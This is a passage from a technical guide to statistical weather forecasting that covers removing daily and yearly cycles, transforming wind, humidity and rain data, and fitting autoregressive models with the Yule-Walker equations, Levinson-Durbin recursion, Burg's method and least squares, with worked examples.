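Ordinary least squares gives the coefficients, because the sines and cosines are known numbers. The first daily pair has a period of 24 hours. The second has a period of 12 hours and lets the fitted temperature rise quickly after sunrise and fall slowly in the evening. *A vector autoregression weather model for electricity supply and demand modeling* (Liu, Roberts and Sioshansi), which covers 61 American cities, uses three pairs for each cycle for temperature and wind, or 13 coefficients including the constant. Forecasts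 with five pairs were about equally accurate. Using a separate average for each hour of each month would require 288 averages. Sunshine needs a different treatment, such as the clear-sky index.

This formula adds the same daily wave in every season, which is often wrong. At Williamsport in summer, the average wind at the windiest time of day is about three times that at the calmest, but from January to March it is only 70% higher. Stein (2022) found that the daily cycle in wind data changed so much with the season that he restricted his analysis to the early morning hours of three weeks in June. A forecaster who needs the whole year can let each daily coefficient vary over the year with its own sine and cosine. With two daily pairs and one yearly pair, plus a constant for each cycle, that makes 5 × 3 = 15 coefficients. The forecaster can instead refit the daily cycle on recent weeks only,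 as Gneiting and colleagues did with a 40-day window.

**The spread.** Anomalies may also vary more at some hours and seasons than at others, and the most variable hours then dominate the fit. Dividing by the standard deviation $s_t$ for that hour and season evens this out:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - c_t}{s_t} \qquad\qquad \hat y_{t+h} = c_{t+h} + s_{t+h}\,\hat z_{t+h}$$

The second equation converts the forecast back, using the average and spread for the hour of the forecast.

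The division does not always improve the model. When Alexander standardised by month and hour, the model errors became evenly spread, but the best $r^2$, the share of variance that the model explains, fell from 0.65 to 0.49. Part of that fall does not mean a worse model, because raw speeds include the regular daily cycle, which counts as explained variance. But the mean square error in his tables also rose, from about 10.3 to 14.4, so his results give no reason to standardise the wind at Williamsport.

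Once the daily and yearly cycles are removed, the autocorrelations should fall smoothly, with no peaks at 24 and 48 hours. The Hamburg temperature anomalies pass this test, since their autocorrelation is still falling between 18 and 24 hours. A model with few lags is then usually enough. *Non-Gaussian Autoregressive Processes with Tukey g-and-h Transformations* (2017) modelled one month of hourly wind speeds, including 12-hour and 24-hour waves, and selected two lags using the Bayesian information criterion.

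Any remaining peaks mean that either the fitted cycle has the wrong shape or the cycle itself varies from day to day, for example with cloud. Liu and colleagues kept lags at every multiple of 24 hours from 48 to 168 in a model that already had sine and cosine terms. In their trials on Los Angeles data, the Akaike criterion was lowest with all lags up to 120 hours.

### Brown, Katz and Murphy's recipe for wind

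In 1984 Barbara Brown, Richard Katz and Allan Murphy published the method that many wind forecasters still follow. They used hourly wind speeds from Goodnoe Hills, Washington. Wind speeds are skewed, with many moderate values, a few very high ones and none below zero. The method takes the square root of the speeds, which brings the high values closer to the rest, then removes the daily cycle, fits an AR model and converts the forecast back to a wind speed.

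In an example with invented numbers, the wind speed at 15:00 is 9 metres per second, so its square root is 3. The square roots for that hour have a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6, which gives $z$ = (3 − 2.4)/0.6 = 1. With an hourly weight of 0.9, the forecast of $z$ for 18:00 is 0.9³ = 0.73. If the mean at 18:00 is 2.1 and the standard deviation is the same, the forecast square root is 2.1 + 0.6 × 0.73 = 2.54. Squaring this gives a forecast wind speed of 6.4 metres per second.

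That figure is too low as an average. Write $\hat w$ for the forecast square root and $e$ for its error, with mean zero and variance $v$. The actual speed is $(\hat w + e)^2$, and its average is

$$\langle(\hat w+e)^2\rangle = \hat w^2 + v$$

In the example, $v$ is 0.36 × (1 − 0.73²) = 0.17, so the average speed is 6.6 metres per second. The bias of the plain square grows with lead time. When the present reading no longer improves the forecast, $v$ reaches 0.36, and the plain square is 4.4 metres per second, 8% below the average of 4.8.

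Without $v$, the squared forecast is still the median, the speed the wind is equally likely to be above or below. The median minimises the MAE and the mean minimises the RMSE, so the forecaster should add $v$ when comparing forecasts on RMSE and leave it out when comparing them on MAE. If the series was transformed with a logarithm instead of a square root, and the errors are normal, the correction is to multiply the back-transformed forecast by $e^{v/2}$.

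Whether the square-root transformation helps depends on the site. Taylor, McSharry and Buizza (2008), in *Wind Power Density Forecasting Using Ensemble Predictions and Time Series Models*, found that it greatly reduced the skewness of midday speeds at a Cornish wind farm. Even so, their models' errors failed a test for normality at three of five farms. Gneiting and colleagues tried the square root at Vansycle, 146 km east of Goodnoe Hills, and got better forecasts without it. Speeds there cluster around two typical values, one for westerly and one for easterly winds, and taking the square root does not make such a distribution normal. The forecast errors at Vansycle were still nearly normal. Least squares can give a useful single forecast without a normal distribution, but ranges such as a 90% interval usually rely on one.

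Laslett, Creagh and Jennings changed the order for hourly winds in Western Australia, standardising first and then taking a shifted square root, $\sqrt{1.96+z}$. They needed the shift because negative standardised values have no real square root.

According to Tylka (2018), in *Characterization of an Autoregressive Model for Forecasting Wind Velocity*, Brown and her co-authors found that their forecasts with this method were accurate only up to about three hours ahead.

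### Wind direction, humidity and rain

Wind direction is an angle, so its arithmetic average can be misleading. The average of 350° and 10° is 180°, a south wind, though both readings are nearly north. The usual remedy is to split the wind into northerly and easterly components. At 5 metres per second, the two readings have northerly components of 4.9 each and easterly components of −0.9 and +0.9, which average to a north wind. *Short term forecasting of surface layer wind speed* (2010) removes the daily cycle from each component separately and then uses two lags, since more did not improve the forecasts. Tylka combined the components into one complex number and fitted a single AR model to it.

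Components give poor forecasts of speed, however. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 5 metres per second from the north or from the south, each component averages zero, so the forecast is calm even though the wind will blow at 5 metres per second. The forecaster should therefore model speed separately when speed is the target. *ARMA based approaches for forecasting the tuple of wind speed and direction* (Erdem and Shi, 2011) compares splitting the wind into components with other approaches, including independent models for speed and direction.

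**Relative humidity** cannot exceed 100%, and on damp nights it stays close to that limit. An AR model does not respect the limit and can forecast 104%. Adelard, Mara and colleagues (2012), in *Elaboration of a New Tool for Weather Data Sequences Generation*, treat humidity as normally distributed, which is adequate where readings stay well below saturation. Elsewhere a forecaster can borrow a method from wind power, whose output has a lower and an upper limit too. In *Approaches for multi-step density forecasts with application to aggregated wind power* (2010), a logarithm left the data far from normal but a logistic transformation brought them close. For humidity $H$ as a fraction, it is

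$$z = \ln\frac{H}{1-H} \qquad\qquad H = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A humidity of 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 2.9. A reading of 100% would become infinite, so the forecaster first caps the data at, say, 99%. Alternatively, the forecaster can predict temperature and dew point, which have no such limit, and calculate the humidity from them.

**Rain** is the hardest case, because no transformation can spread out a pile of identical zeros. *Scalable non-separable spatio-temporal Gaussian process models for large-scale short-term weather prediction* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. One models separately whether it rains and how much. The other assumes a hidden variable $w$ that can be negative, and sets the rain to

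$$y = \max(0, w)^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 2$, a hidden value of 1.2 gives 1.44 mm, and any negative value gives a dry hour. The hidden variable can follow an AR model, as it does in *A Censored Bayesian Hierarchical Model For Precipitation* (2014) for weekly rainfall. But its values in dry periods are unknown and have to be simulated, so this benchmark is no longer quick to compute.

Forecasting only whether it will rain is much simpler. Suppose 8% of hours are wet, coded as 1, and the rest are dry, coded as 0. If rain follows 60% of wet hours, it must follow about 3.5% of dry hours to keep the total at 8%. The autocorrelation at one hour is then 0.60 − 0.035 = 0.565. The mixture of persistence and climatology forecasts 0.08 + 0.565 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.60 after a wet hour and 0.08 − 0.565 × 0.08 = 0.035 after a dry one. These forecasts equal the actual probabilities of rain after wet and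 dry hours, so the mixture is already a sound benchmark for the chance of rain in the next hour.

### Estimating the cycle from past data only

The most common mistake is to calculate $c_t$ and $s_t$ from the whole record before setting aside a test period, so the test readings influence the average that the forecaster subtracts from them.

Suppose a series covers five years, the last year is the test, and the climatology for each date and hour is the plain average of the available readings. Let $s^2$ be the year-to-year variance of the readings for a given date and hour. If the average includes the test year, the mean square error of climatology in that year is $(1-\tfrac15)s^2 = 0.8s^2$. If the average uses only the four earlier years, as it would in real use, the error is $(1+\tfrac14)s^2 = 1.25s^2$. Including the test year therefore makes the RMSE look 20% smaller than it is.

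Fitting sines and cosines reduces the effect of the leak, because each coefficient is estimated from thousands of readings, but does not remove it. An exceptionally hot test summer still raises the fitted summer average and shrinks its own anomalies. Any new model that takes these anomalies as input also gains from the leak, so the comparison can wrongly favor either the new model or the benchmark.

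All estimates used to prepare the series, including the spread and the parameters of any transformation, should come from the training data alone. Taylor and colleagues estimated theirs on data up to the end of 2002 and tested on the following 18 months. Tylka rotated his wind data to line up with the prevailing direction, and applied the angle from 2001–2010 unchanged to the test years. Gneiting and colleagues moved the training window forward with each forecast, so it always held the most recent data. Splitting a series into wave components before setting aside the test data causes a more serious leak of test information into training, which is better discussed with the scoring of new models.

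### Subtracting the cycle or differencing

Differencing is the other standard way to remove a cycle. The forecaster subtracts the reading from 24 hours earlier and models $y_t - y_{t-24}$. Because there is no average to estimate, this doesn't need a long record, and it adapts at once if the cycle changes.

The price is that yesterday's anomaly enters every value. Suppose a forecaster carries the latest difference forward:

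$$\hat y_{t+h} = y_{t+h-24} + (y_t - y_{t-24})$$

With an hourly weight of 0.9 and a lead time of six hours, persistence of the 24-hour differences has a mean square error of $1.94s^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the anomalies. Anomaly persistence with a known cycle has an error of $0.94s^2$. Differencing also changes the autocorrelation at 24 hours from 0.08 for the anomalies to −0.46 for their differences. An AR model of the differences needs at least 24 lags to represent this correlation, although removing the cycle was meant to avoid such long models.

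Subtracting the previous reading, $y_t - y_{t-1}$, suits a series that wanders without returning to any average, but weather anomalies do return. Liu and colleagues removed the cycles from 16 years of hourly data and ran a standard test for such wandering at several of their cities. They rejected it at every city tested, with $p$-values below 0.01, and concluded that fixed cycles suit the data better. At lead times of a few minutes, the choice between differencing and fixed cycles hardly matters, because the anomaly has little time to shrink.

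With a year or more of data, subtracting a fitted cycle is better than differencing over 24 hours for temperature and wind. Differencing is a stopgap for stations that have only a few weeks of readings, or where a new instrument or site has made the old averages useless.

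## Fitting an autoregressive model with the Yule-Walker equations

After the daily and yearly cycles are removed from the series, the Yule-Walker equations give the weights $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_p$ that turn the last $p$ anomalies into a forecast. The equations use the autocorrelations at lags 1 to $p$. With one lag they reduce to $\phi_1=\rho_1$, the weight of the mixture. With more lags the weights depend on one another, so the forecaster has to solve for them together.

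### Deriving the equations

Multiply both sides of the AR($p$) model by an earlier value $x_{t-k}$, with $k$ between 1 and $p$, and average over many times $t$:

$$\langle x_t x_{t-k}\rangle = \phi_1\langle x_{t-1}x_{t-k}\rangle + \dots + \phi_p\langle x_{t-p}x_{t-k}\rangle + \langle \varepsilon_t x_{t-k}\rangle$$

The last average is zero, because the random error at time $t$ has no connection with the values before it. In a stationary series each of the other averages depends only on how far apart the two values are, so $\langle x_{t-j}x_{t-k}\rangle = \rho_{k-j}s^2$, where $\rho_0=1$ and $\rho_{-k}=\rho_k$. Dividing by the variance $s^2$ leaves

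$$\rho_k = \phi_1\rho_{k-1} + \phi_2\rho_{k-2} + \dots + \phi_p\rho_{k-p}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,p$$

These are $p$ linear equations for $p$ unknown weights. In matrix form they are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho_1 & \cdots & \rho_{p-1}\\ \rho_1 & 1 & \cdots & \rho_{p-2}\\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots\\ \rho_{p-1} & \rho_{p-2} & \cdots & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\phi_1\\ \phi_2\\ \vdots\\ \phi_p\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\rho_1\\ \rho_2\\ \vdots\\ \rho_p\end{pmatrix}$$

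Multiplying the model by $x_t$ itself gives the variance of the random error, which is also the mean square error of the one-step forecast:

$$\sigma^2 = s^2\left(1 - \phi_1\rho_1 - \phi_2\rho_2 - \dots - \phi_p\rho_p\right)$$

The Yule-Walker equations also give the weighted sum of the last $p$ anomalies that forecasts with the smallest mean square error. They result from setting the derivative of that error with respect to each weight to zero. This derivation does not assume an AR model, so the weights are the best available even if the atmosphere does not follow one, provided that its autocorrelations stay the same.

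### An example with two lags

Suppose the hourly temperature anomalies at a station have an autocorrelation of 0.90 at one hour and 0.78 at two hours. The equations are

$$\phi_1 + 0.90\,\phi_2 = 0.90$$
$$0.90\,\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 0.78$$

Subtracting 0.90 times the upper equation from the lower one leaves $0.19\,\phi_2 = -0.03$, so $\phi_2=-0.158$ and $\phi_1=1.042$. The one-step error variance, as a share of $s^2$, is $1 - 1.042\times0.90 + 0.158\times0.78 = 0.185$. The table compares this with the simpler forecasts, also as shares of $s^2$. The two-step figures for the AR models come from feeding the one-step forecast back into the model.

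| Forecast | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.200 | 0.440 |
| AR(1) | 0.190 | 0.393 |
| AR(2) | 0.185 | 0.386 |

If the standard deviation of the anomalies is 3 °C, the RMSE of a one-hour forecast is 1.34 °C for persistence, 1.31 °C for AR(1) and 1.29 °C for AR(2). Adding the second lag lowers the RMSE by 0.02 °C.

A weight above 1 looks odd, but the AR(2) forecast makes more sense in another arrangement:

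$$1.042\,x_t - 0.158\,x_{t-1} = 0.884\,x_t + 0.158\,(x_t - x_{t-1})$$

The forecast anomaly is the present anomaly reduced by about 12%, plus 16% of the change over the last hour. If the present anomaly is +4 °C, the forecast is +3.7 °C when the anomaly an hour earlier was +3 °C, and +3.4 °C when it was +5 °C. The AR(1) model forecasts +3.6 °C in both cases.

For any two correlations, the solution is

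$$\phi_2 = \frac{\rho_2-\rho_1^2}{1-\rho_1^2}, \qquad \phi_1 = \rho_1(1-\phi_2)$$

The second weight is zero when the lag-2 correlation $\rho_2$ equals $\rho_1^2$, which is 0.81 here. In that case, a reading affects the one two hours later only through the reading in between, and an AR(1) model is enough. The second weight is negative when $\rho_2$ is below $\rho_1^2$, so recent changes tend to continue, and positive when $\rho_2$ is above it, so they tend to reverse.

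### The Levinson-Durbin recursion

Solving the equations for $p$ lags, here 24, by general elimination takes a number of multiplications that grows with $p^3$. The entries along each diagonal of the matrix are equal, and a method that uses this pattern needs only about $p^2$ multiplications. Baran and Oppenheim (2013), in *A Derivation of the Recursive Solution to the Autocorrelation Normal Equations*, trace the method to an appendix that Levinson wrote for Norbert Wiener's book on extrapolating time series, and to a later modification by Durbin.

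The method starts with no lags and adds one at a time. Write $\phi_{m,j}$ for weight number $j$ in the model with $m$ lags, and $v_m$ for that model's one-step error variance as a share of $s^2$. With no lags the forecast is climatology, so $v_0=1$. For $m=1,2,\dots,p$:

1. Calculate the weight of the new lag: $\displaystyle k_m = \frac{\rho_m - \sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\phi_{m-1,j}\,\rho_{m-j}}{v_{m-1}}$ and set $\phi_{m,m}=k_m$.
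2. Correct the old weights: $\phi_{m,j} = \phi_{m-1,j} - k_m\,\phi_{m-1,m-j}$ for $j=1,\dots,m-1$.
3. Reduce the error variance: $v_m = v_{m-1}(1-k_m^2)$.

For the example station, the first round gives $k_1=0.90$ and $v_1=1-0.81=0.19$. The second round gives $k_2=(0.78-0.90\times0.90)/0.19=-0.158$, changes the old weight to $0.90+0.158\times0.90=1.042$, and lowers the error variance to $0.19\times(1-0.158^2)=0.185$.

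To see why this works, let $f$ be the error in forecasting $x_t$ from the $m-1$ readings before it, and let $b$ be the error in estimating $x_{t-m}$ from the same readings, which all come after it. Autocorrelations are the same forwards and backwards in time, so the backward estimate uses the same weights in reverse order, and both errors have variance $v_{m-1}s^2$.

The error $b$ is the part of the oldest reading that cannot be predicted from the readings in between, so it is all that the new lag can add to the forecast. The best correction to the old forecast is $b$ times the ratio $\langle fb\rangle/\langle b^2\rangle$. Because $f$ is uncorrelated with the readings in between, $\langle fb\rangle$ equals $\langle f\,x_{t-m}\rangle$, which is the numerator in step 1 times $s^2$. The ratio is therefore $k_m$. Writing out the old forecast plus $k_m b$ gives the corrected weights in step 2.

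Since $f$ and $b$ have equal variances, $k_m$, the last weight at round $m$ of the recursion, is also their correlation. This is the partial autocorrelation at lag $m$, which is the correlation between two readings $m$ steps apart after removing what the readings in between explain. Its square is the fraction by which adding lag $m$ reduces the one-step squared error.

The six-hourly Hamburg anomalies, with correlations of 0.844, 0.731, 0.705 and 0.690, give a longer run of the recursion:

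| Lags | New partial autocorrelation | Error variance (share of $s^2$) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.288 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.286 | 0.789, 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.256 | 0.268 | 0.773, −0.137, 0.256 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.264 | 0.744, −0.122, 0.171, 0.110 |

The second lag barely reduces the squared error, but the third cuts it by 6.5%. A forecaster who stopped at the first small partial autocorrelation would leave out the third lag. Using all four lags lowers the six-hour RMSE from about 2.1 to 2.0 °C. The recursion also fits every smaller model, so it gives the error variances for choosing the number of lags, which the next section covers.

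### Forecasting several steps ahead

Feeding the one-step AR(2) forecast back into the model, or iterating it, gives the forecast two steps ahead:

$$\hat x_{t+2} = \phi_1(\phi_1x_t+\phi_2x_{t-1}) + \phi_2x_t = (\phi_1^2+\phi_2)\,x_t + \phi_1\phi_2\,x_{t-1}$$

With the example's weights, the iterated forecast is $0.928\,x_t-0.165\,x_{t-1}$. Its error is the random error of the second hour plus $\phi_1$ times the random error of the first. The variance of this error is $(1+\phi_1^2)\sigma^2$, or $2.086\times0.185=0.386$ of $s^2$.

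For longer lead times, let $\psi_j$ be the effect that a random error of 1 °C still has $j$ steps later. It follows from the model itself, with $\psi_0=1$ and $\psi_j=0$ for negative $j$:

$$\psi_j = \phi_1\psi_{j-1}+\dots+\phi_p\psi_{j-p}, \qquad \text{error variance at } h \text{ steps} = \sigma^2\left(1+\psi_1^2+\dots+\psi_{h-1}^2\right)$$

In a stationary model the effects die away. The forecast then decays to the mean, and the error variance grows towards $s^2$, the error of climatology. The next table follows the example station after anomalies of +3 °C an hour ago and +4 °C now, with a standard deviation of 3 °C:

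| Hours ahead | AR(2) forecast (°C) | AR(2) RMSE (°C) | Persistence RMSE (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 1.29 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.86 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.71 | 3.22 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 2.96 | 3.87 |

Most of the advantage over persistence at six and twelve hours comes from the decay towards the mean, not from the second lag. At six hours, the mixture of persistence and climatology would also have an RMSE of 2.7 °C.

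The other approach is a direct forecast, which fits separate weights for each lead time. The Yule-Walker matrix stays the same, and only the right-hand side changes, to $\rho_h,\rho_{h+1},\dots,\rho_{h+p-1}$. If the series follows the fitted model exactly, the two approaches give the same weights. In the example, the AR(2) model implies a lag-3 correlation of 0.671, and with that value the direct two-step weights are again 0.928 and −0.165. If the measured lag-3 correlation is 0.70 instead, the direct weights become 0.789 and −0.011, and the squared error is 0.392, only 1% lower than the iterated forecast's 0.396.

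Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, question the common belief that iterated forecasts are always more biased than direct ones. They prove that any pair of direct two-step weights can also be obtained by iterating a one-step model. Given the target weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the one-step weight $b_1$ must satisfy $b_1^3-\alpha_1b_1+\alpha_2=0$, and a cubic equation always has a real solution. The iterated linear model is therefore no less flexible than the direct one in this case.

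The two forecasts can still differ in practice, because fitting one step ahead may not find the model that reproduces the best two-step forecast. In the example with a lag-3 correlation of 0.70, that model has one-step weights of 0.895 and −0.012. The Yule-Walker equations instead give 1.042 and −0.158, which are better for one-step forecasts.

Instrument noise can widen the gap between iterated and direct forecasts. Suppose the true anomaly has an hourly weight of 0.9, and random sensor noise makes up 5% of the variance of the readings. The autocorrelation of the readings at lag $k$ is then $0.95\times0.9^k$. A one-lag model has a weight of 0.855, and iterating it for six hours gives $0.855^6=0.39$. The direct weight is $0.95\times0.9^6=0.50$. The iterated weight is too small because it includes the noise factor of 0.95 six times instead of once. The expected squared error is 0.758 of the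 variance of the readings for the iterated forecast and 0.745 for the direct one. In simulations, Green and colleagues also found that direct forecasts did better when measurement noise dominated, while iterated forecasts did better when random changes in the process itself were strong.

More lags also reduce the problem, since averaging over several readings filters out some of the noise. This table adds an AR(4) model to the earlier 24-hour comparison at Hamburg, with squared errors calculated from the correlations:

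| 24-hour forecast | Squared error (share of $s^2$) | RMSE (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1), iterated four times | 0.557 | 2.9 |
| AR(1), direct | 0.524 | 2.8 |
| AR(4), iterated four times | 0.503 | 2.8 |

The iterated AR(4) model has a smaller error than the direct AR(1) model, so the iterated AR(1) model does poorly because it has too few lags. With enough lags, iterating is more convenient for a benchmark, since anyone can reproduce the forecasts at all lead times from a single set of weights.

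### A solution that is always stationary

In real use the forecaster has to estimate the autocorrelations from a finite record of $N$ anomalies. The usual estimate is

$$\hat\rho_k = \frac{\hat r_k}{\hat r_0}, \qquad \hat r_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N-k}x_t\,x_{t+k}$$

The sum has only $N-k$ products, but it is divided by $N$ because dividing by $N-k$ can give an autocorrelation above 1. For example, anomalies of 1, 0 and 1 °C have a variance of 2/3 °C², and their only product at lag 2 is 1 °C². Dividing by $N-k=1$ gives an autocorrelation of 1.5, while dividing by $N=3$ gives 0.5.

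With the divisor $N$, the partial autocorrelations from the recursion always lie between −1 and 1. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Levinson-Durbin Recursion* (2006), this guarantees a stable model, whose forecasts cannot grow without limit. The guarantee holds only for a complete record. If gaps mean that a different set of pairs is averaged at each lag, the estimates may not form a valid autocovariance function, and the model can be unstable.

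This guarantee is a common reason for choosing the method. Ziel, Steinert and Husmann (2015), in *Forecasting day ahead electricity spot prices*, chose it for their AR benchmark because the solution is always stationary. They tested every number of lags up to 1,400 on hourly prices and usually selected more than 336, or two weeks. They needed such long models because they had left the weekly cycle in the series. A solver whose running time grows with $p^2$ matters much more for models that long than for the few lags that weather anomalies need.

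### The bias towards zero

Because of the divisor $N$, the estimate $\hat r_k$ is on average $1-k/N$ times the true value, so the estimated correlations fall off a little too quickly. With a week of hourly data, the error at lag 1 is under 1%. But the recursion divides by $v_{m-1}$, which is very small when correlations are near 1, as they usually are for hourly or ten-minute weather readings. A tiny error in the correlation then changes $v_{m-1}$ by a large fraction.

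Take ten-minute temperatures with correlations of 0.990 at one step and 0.970 at two. The partial autocorrelations are 0.99 and −0.50, and the true weights are 1.485 and −0.500, so each change tends to continue at half its size. In a record of one day, or 144 readings, the factor $1-1/144$ lowers the lag-1 correlation from 0.990 to 0.983. This raises $1-\rho_1^2$ from 0.020 to 0.033. The numerator in the formula for the second weight hardly changes, so that weight shrinks by 41%. The table gives the weights after this bias for three record lengths, and the resulting increase in the one-step squared error:

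| Record | First weight | Second weight | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day (144 readings) | 1.273 | −0.295 | 6.2% |
| One week (1,008 readings) | 1.439 | −0.455 | 0.3% |
| 30 days (4,320 readings) | 1.473 | −0.489 | 0.02% |

The random scatter in estimating $p$ weights adds about $p/N$ to the squared error with any method, or 1.4% with one day of data and 0.2% with a week. Within a week, the bias shrinks to about the size of this scatter. Even with one day of data, the biased model has a squared error 21% below that of persistence.

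*Finite-Sample Bias Propagation in Autoregressive Estimation With the Yule–Walker Method* (Broersen, 2009) analyses the effect in general and gives much worse cases. The bias is strong only if a partial autocorrelation close to 1 or −1 comes before the last lag of the model, because the error enters the estimates for later lags through the denominator. An AR(1) model therefore has almost none of this bias. Adding more lags does not correct the bias.

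In one of Broersen's simulations, of an AR(7) process with 100 values per record, one-step forecasts from the Yule-Walker models had on average about twice the lowest possible squared error. Forecasts from models fitted with Burg's method, described below, had a squared error about 11% above the lowest possible. The corresponding model errors were 102.3 and 10.7, where model error is the relative excess in one-step squared error multiplied by $N$, the number of values per record.

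Broersen also calculates how long a record must be for the bias not to exceed the scatter. The required length is 125,000 values, or 14 years of hourly data, for the AR(7) process and 33,500 values for an AR(3) process with three partial autocorrelations of 0.9. This threshold is far stricter than a forecaster needs, because at 33,500 values the bias of the AR(3) model adds only 3/33,500, or 0.009%, to the squared error.

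An earlier warning came from nuclear engineering, where operators use AR models of reactor noise to detect malfunctions. De Hoon, van der Hagen and colleagues (1996) reported in *Why Yule-Walker should not be used for autoregressive modelling* that the usual estimation methods generally agree, but that Yule-Walker can give wrong weights for nearly periodic signals. For example, Yule-Walker gave poor estimates on a 1994 benchmark test of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They recommended Burg's method as the best alternative.

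Raw temperature is nearly periodic because of its daily cycle, so removing that cycle first also removes the main reason to expect this failure in temperature forecasts.

Broersen reports that de Hoon and colleagues linked the size of the bias to the condition number of the correlation matrix, which measures how strongly small errors in the correlations can change the weights. For two lags it is $(1+\rho_1)/(1-\rho_1)$, which is 19 when the lag-one correlation $\rho_1$ is 0.90 and 199 when it is 0.99. Broersen objects that this number does not depend on the length of the record, whereas the bias disappears as the record grows. The condition number quickly indicates sensitivity, but the forecaster still has to compare it with the amount of data.

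### Least squares, Burg's method and maximum likelihood

**Least squares** picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared one-step errors over the record. For one lag, *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* sets the two estimates side by side:

$$\hat\phi_{\text{LS}} = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{N}x_tx_{t-1}}{\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}x_t^2} \qquad\qquad \hat\phi_{\text{YW}} = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{N}x_tx_{t-1}}{\sum_{t=1}^{N}x_t^2}$$

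*The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (2009) points out that the Yule-Walker and least-squares estimates differ only by one squared value in the denominator. The difference can matter in a very short record. With anomalies of 1, 2 and 3 °C, least squares gives a coefficient of 8/5 = 1.6, and the next three forecasts are 4.8, 7.7 and 12.3 °C. Yule-Walker gives 8/14 = 0.57. Least squares does not guarantee a stationary model, so a forecaster who refits automatically on short windows should check that each fitted model is stationary.

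**Burg's method** uses the recursion but skips the autocorrelations. At each round it calculates the forward errors $f$ and backward errors $b$ over the record and chooses the new partial autocorrelation that minimises the sum of their squares:

$$k_m = \frac{2\sum f\,b}{\sum\left(f^2+b^2\right)}$$

Since $|2fb|$ is never larger than $f^2+b^2$, $k_m$ cannot exceed 1 in size, and the model is as stable as with Yule-Walker. For the three anomalies above, the formula gives 16/18 = 0.89. The method does not shrink the correlations by a factor of $1-k/N$.

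**Maximum likelihood** picks the weights that make the observed record most probable, assuming normal errors. If the calculation takes the first $p$ values as given, it reduces to least squares. The exact version also includes the probability of those first values and needs a numerical search.

Zhang and McLeod, in *Computer Algebra Derivation of the Bias of Linear Estimators of Autoregressive Models*, calculated the bias of Yule-Walker, least squares and Burg's method for long but finite records. Least squares and Burg's method have the same bias for one, two and three lags. For AR(2) with a known mean, that shared bias is $-\phi_1/N$ in the first weight and $-(1+3\phi_2)/N$ in the second. In the ten-minute example with one day of data, these formulas give average weights of about 1.475 and −0.497 for both methods, compared with 1.273 and −0.295 for Yule-Walker.

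The gap depends heavily on the partial autocorrelations. In an AR(3) model with all three at 0.25, Zhang and McLeod find a bias in the third weight of −2.3/N for Burg's method and −3.1/N for Yule-Walker. With all three at 0.90, the figures are −5.5/N and −137/N. In a record of 1,000 values, the third weight, whose true value is 0.90, would then average 0.89 with Burg's method and 0.76 with Yule-Walker. The methods rank the same way in their simulations, but the simulated results differ noticeably from the formulas when the partial autocorrelations are this strong.

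For a single lag, the choice hardly matters even in tiny records. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, simulated 10,000 series for each true weight from −0.95 to 0.95. These are the averages over all true weights, with the RMSE of the estimated weight itself:

| Method | Bias, 15 values | RMSE, 15 values | Bias, 30 values | RMSE, 30 values |
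|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum likelihood | −0.080 | 0.263 | −0.037 | 0.171 |
| Burg | −0.081 | 0.263 | −0.038 | 0.172 |
| Yule-Walker | −0.079 | 0.265 | −0.038 | 0.175 |

With one lag, all three methods are biased by the same amount, so the bias comes from the short record and not from the Yule-Walker equations. With two lags, Yule-Walker was clearly the most biased. Sørbye and colleagues also offer a correction that removes nearly all of the bias but makes the estimates more variable. For exact maximum likelihood, the RMSE of the weight rises from 0.263 to 0.286 with 15 values and from 0.171 to 0.174 with 30. An unbiased weight is useful for studying the process itself, but the correction does not help a forecaster.

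Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, trained neural networks on simulated AR series to estimate the weights or forecast directly. In their simulations, the networks were more accurate than maximum likelihood. This could help when records are short, but a benchmark that depends on a particular trained network is harder for others to rebuild.

### When the choice of method matters

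For the hourly station with correlations of 0.90 and 0.78, the Yule-Walker weights change from 1.0421 and −0.1579 to 1.0418 and −0.1577 with a year of data, which is too little to matter in any forecast. At Hamburg, a record of only 30 days (120 readings) would lower the four partial autocorrelations from 0.844, 0.065, 0.256 and 0.110 to 0.837, 0.061, 0.239 and 0.099. Weather anomalies at intervals of an hour or more usually have one large partial autocorrelation followed by small ones, whereas the worst published cases have several large ones in a row.

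*Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* (2025) notes that, in theory, least squares and Yule-Walker become equivalent as a stable series gets longer, but it favors least squares because that method has lower bias in small samples. *Estimation methods of Matrix-valued AR model* (2025), which models a table of values at each time step, finds similar MAE and RMSE for Yule-Walker, Burg's method and least squares.

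The choice of estimator matters when readings are minutes apart, the series is smooth, and the forecaster refits on the last day or few days. Burg's method is then the better default, because it is about as fast as Yule-Walker and just as stable. *A Note on Autoregressive Modeling* (2009) recommends a Burg-type estimate for stationary series in general. If the record is long, the forecaster can keep Yule-Walker because it is simpler.

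Short sampling intervals are also a problem for least squares. Harlim, Hong and Robbins (2014) found in *An Algebraic Method for Constructing Stable and Consistent Autoregressive Filters* that AR models fitted by regression are accurate only with large data sets and are sensitive to the time between readings. They proposed three-lag models that use only the signal's energy and correlation time from the data. These models gave better short-range forecasts than the regression fit for an index of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a large-scale wave pattern in the tropical atmosphere.

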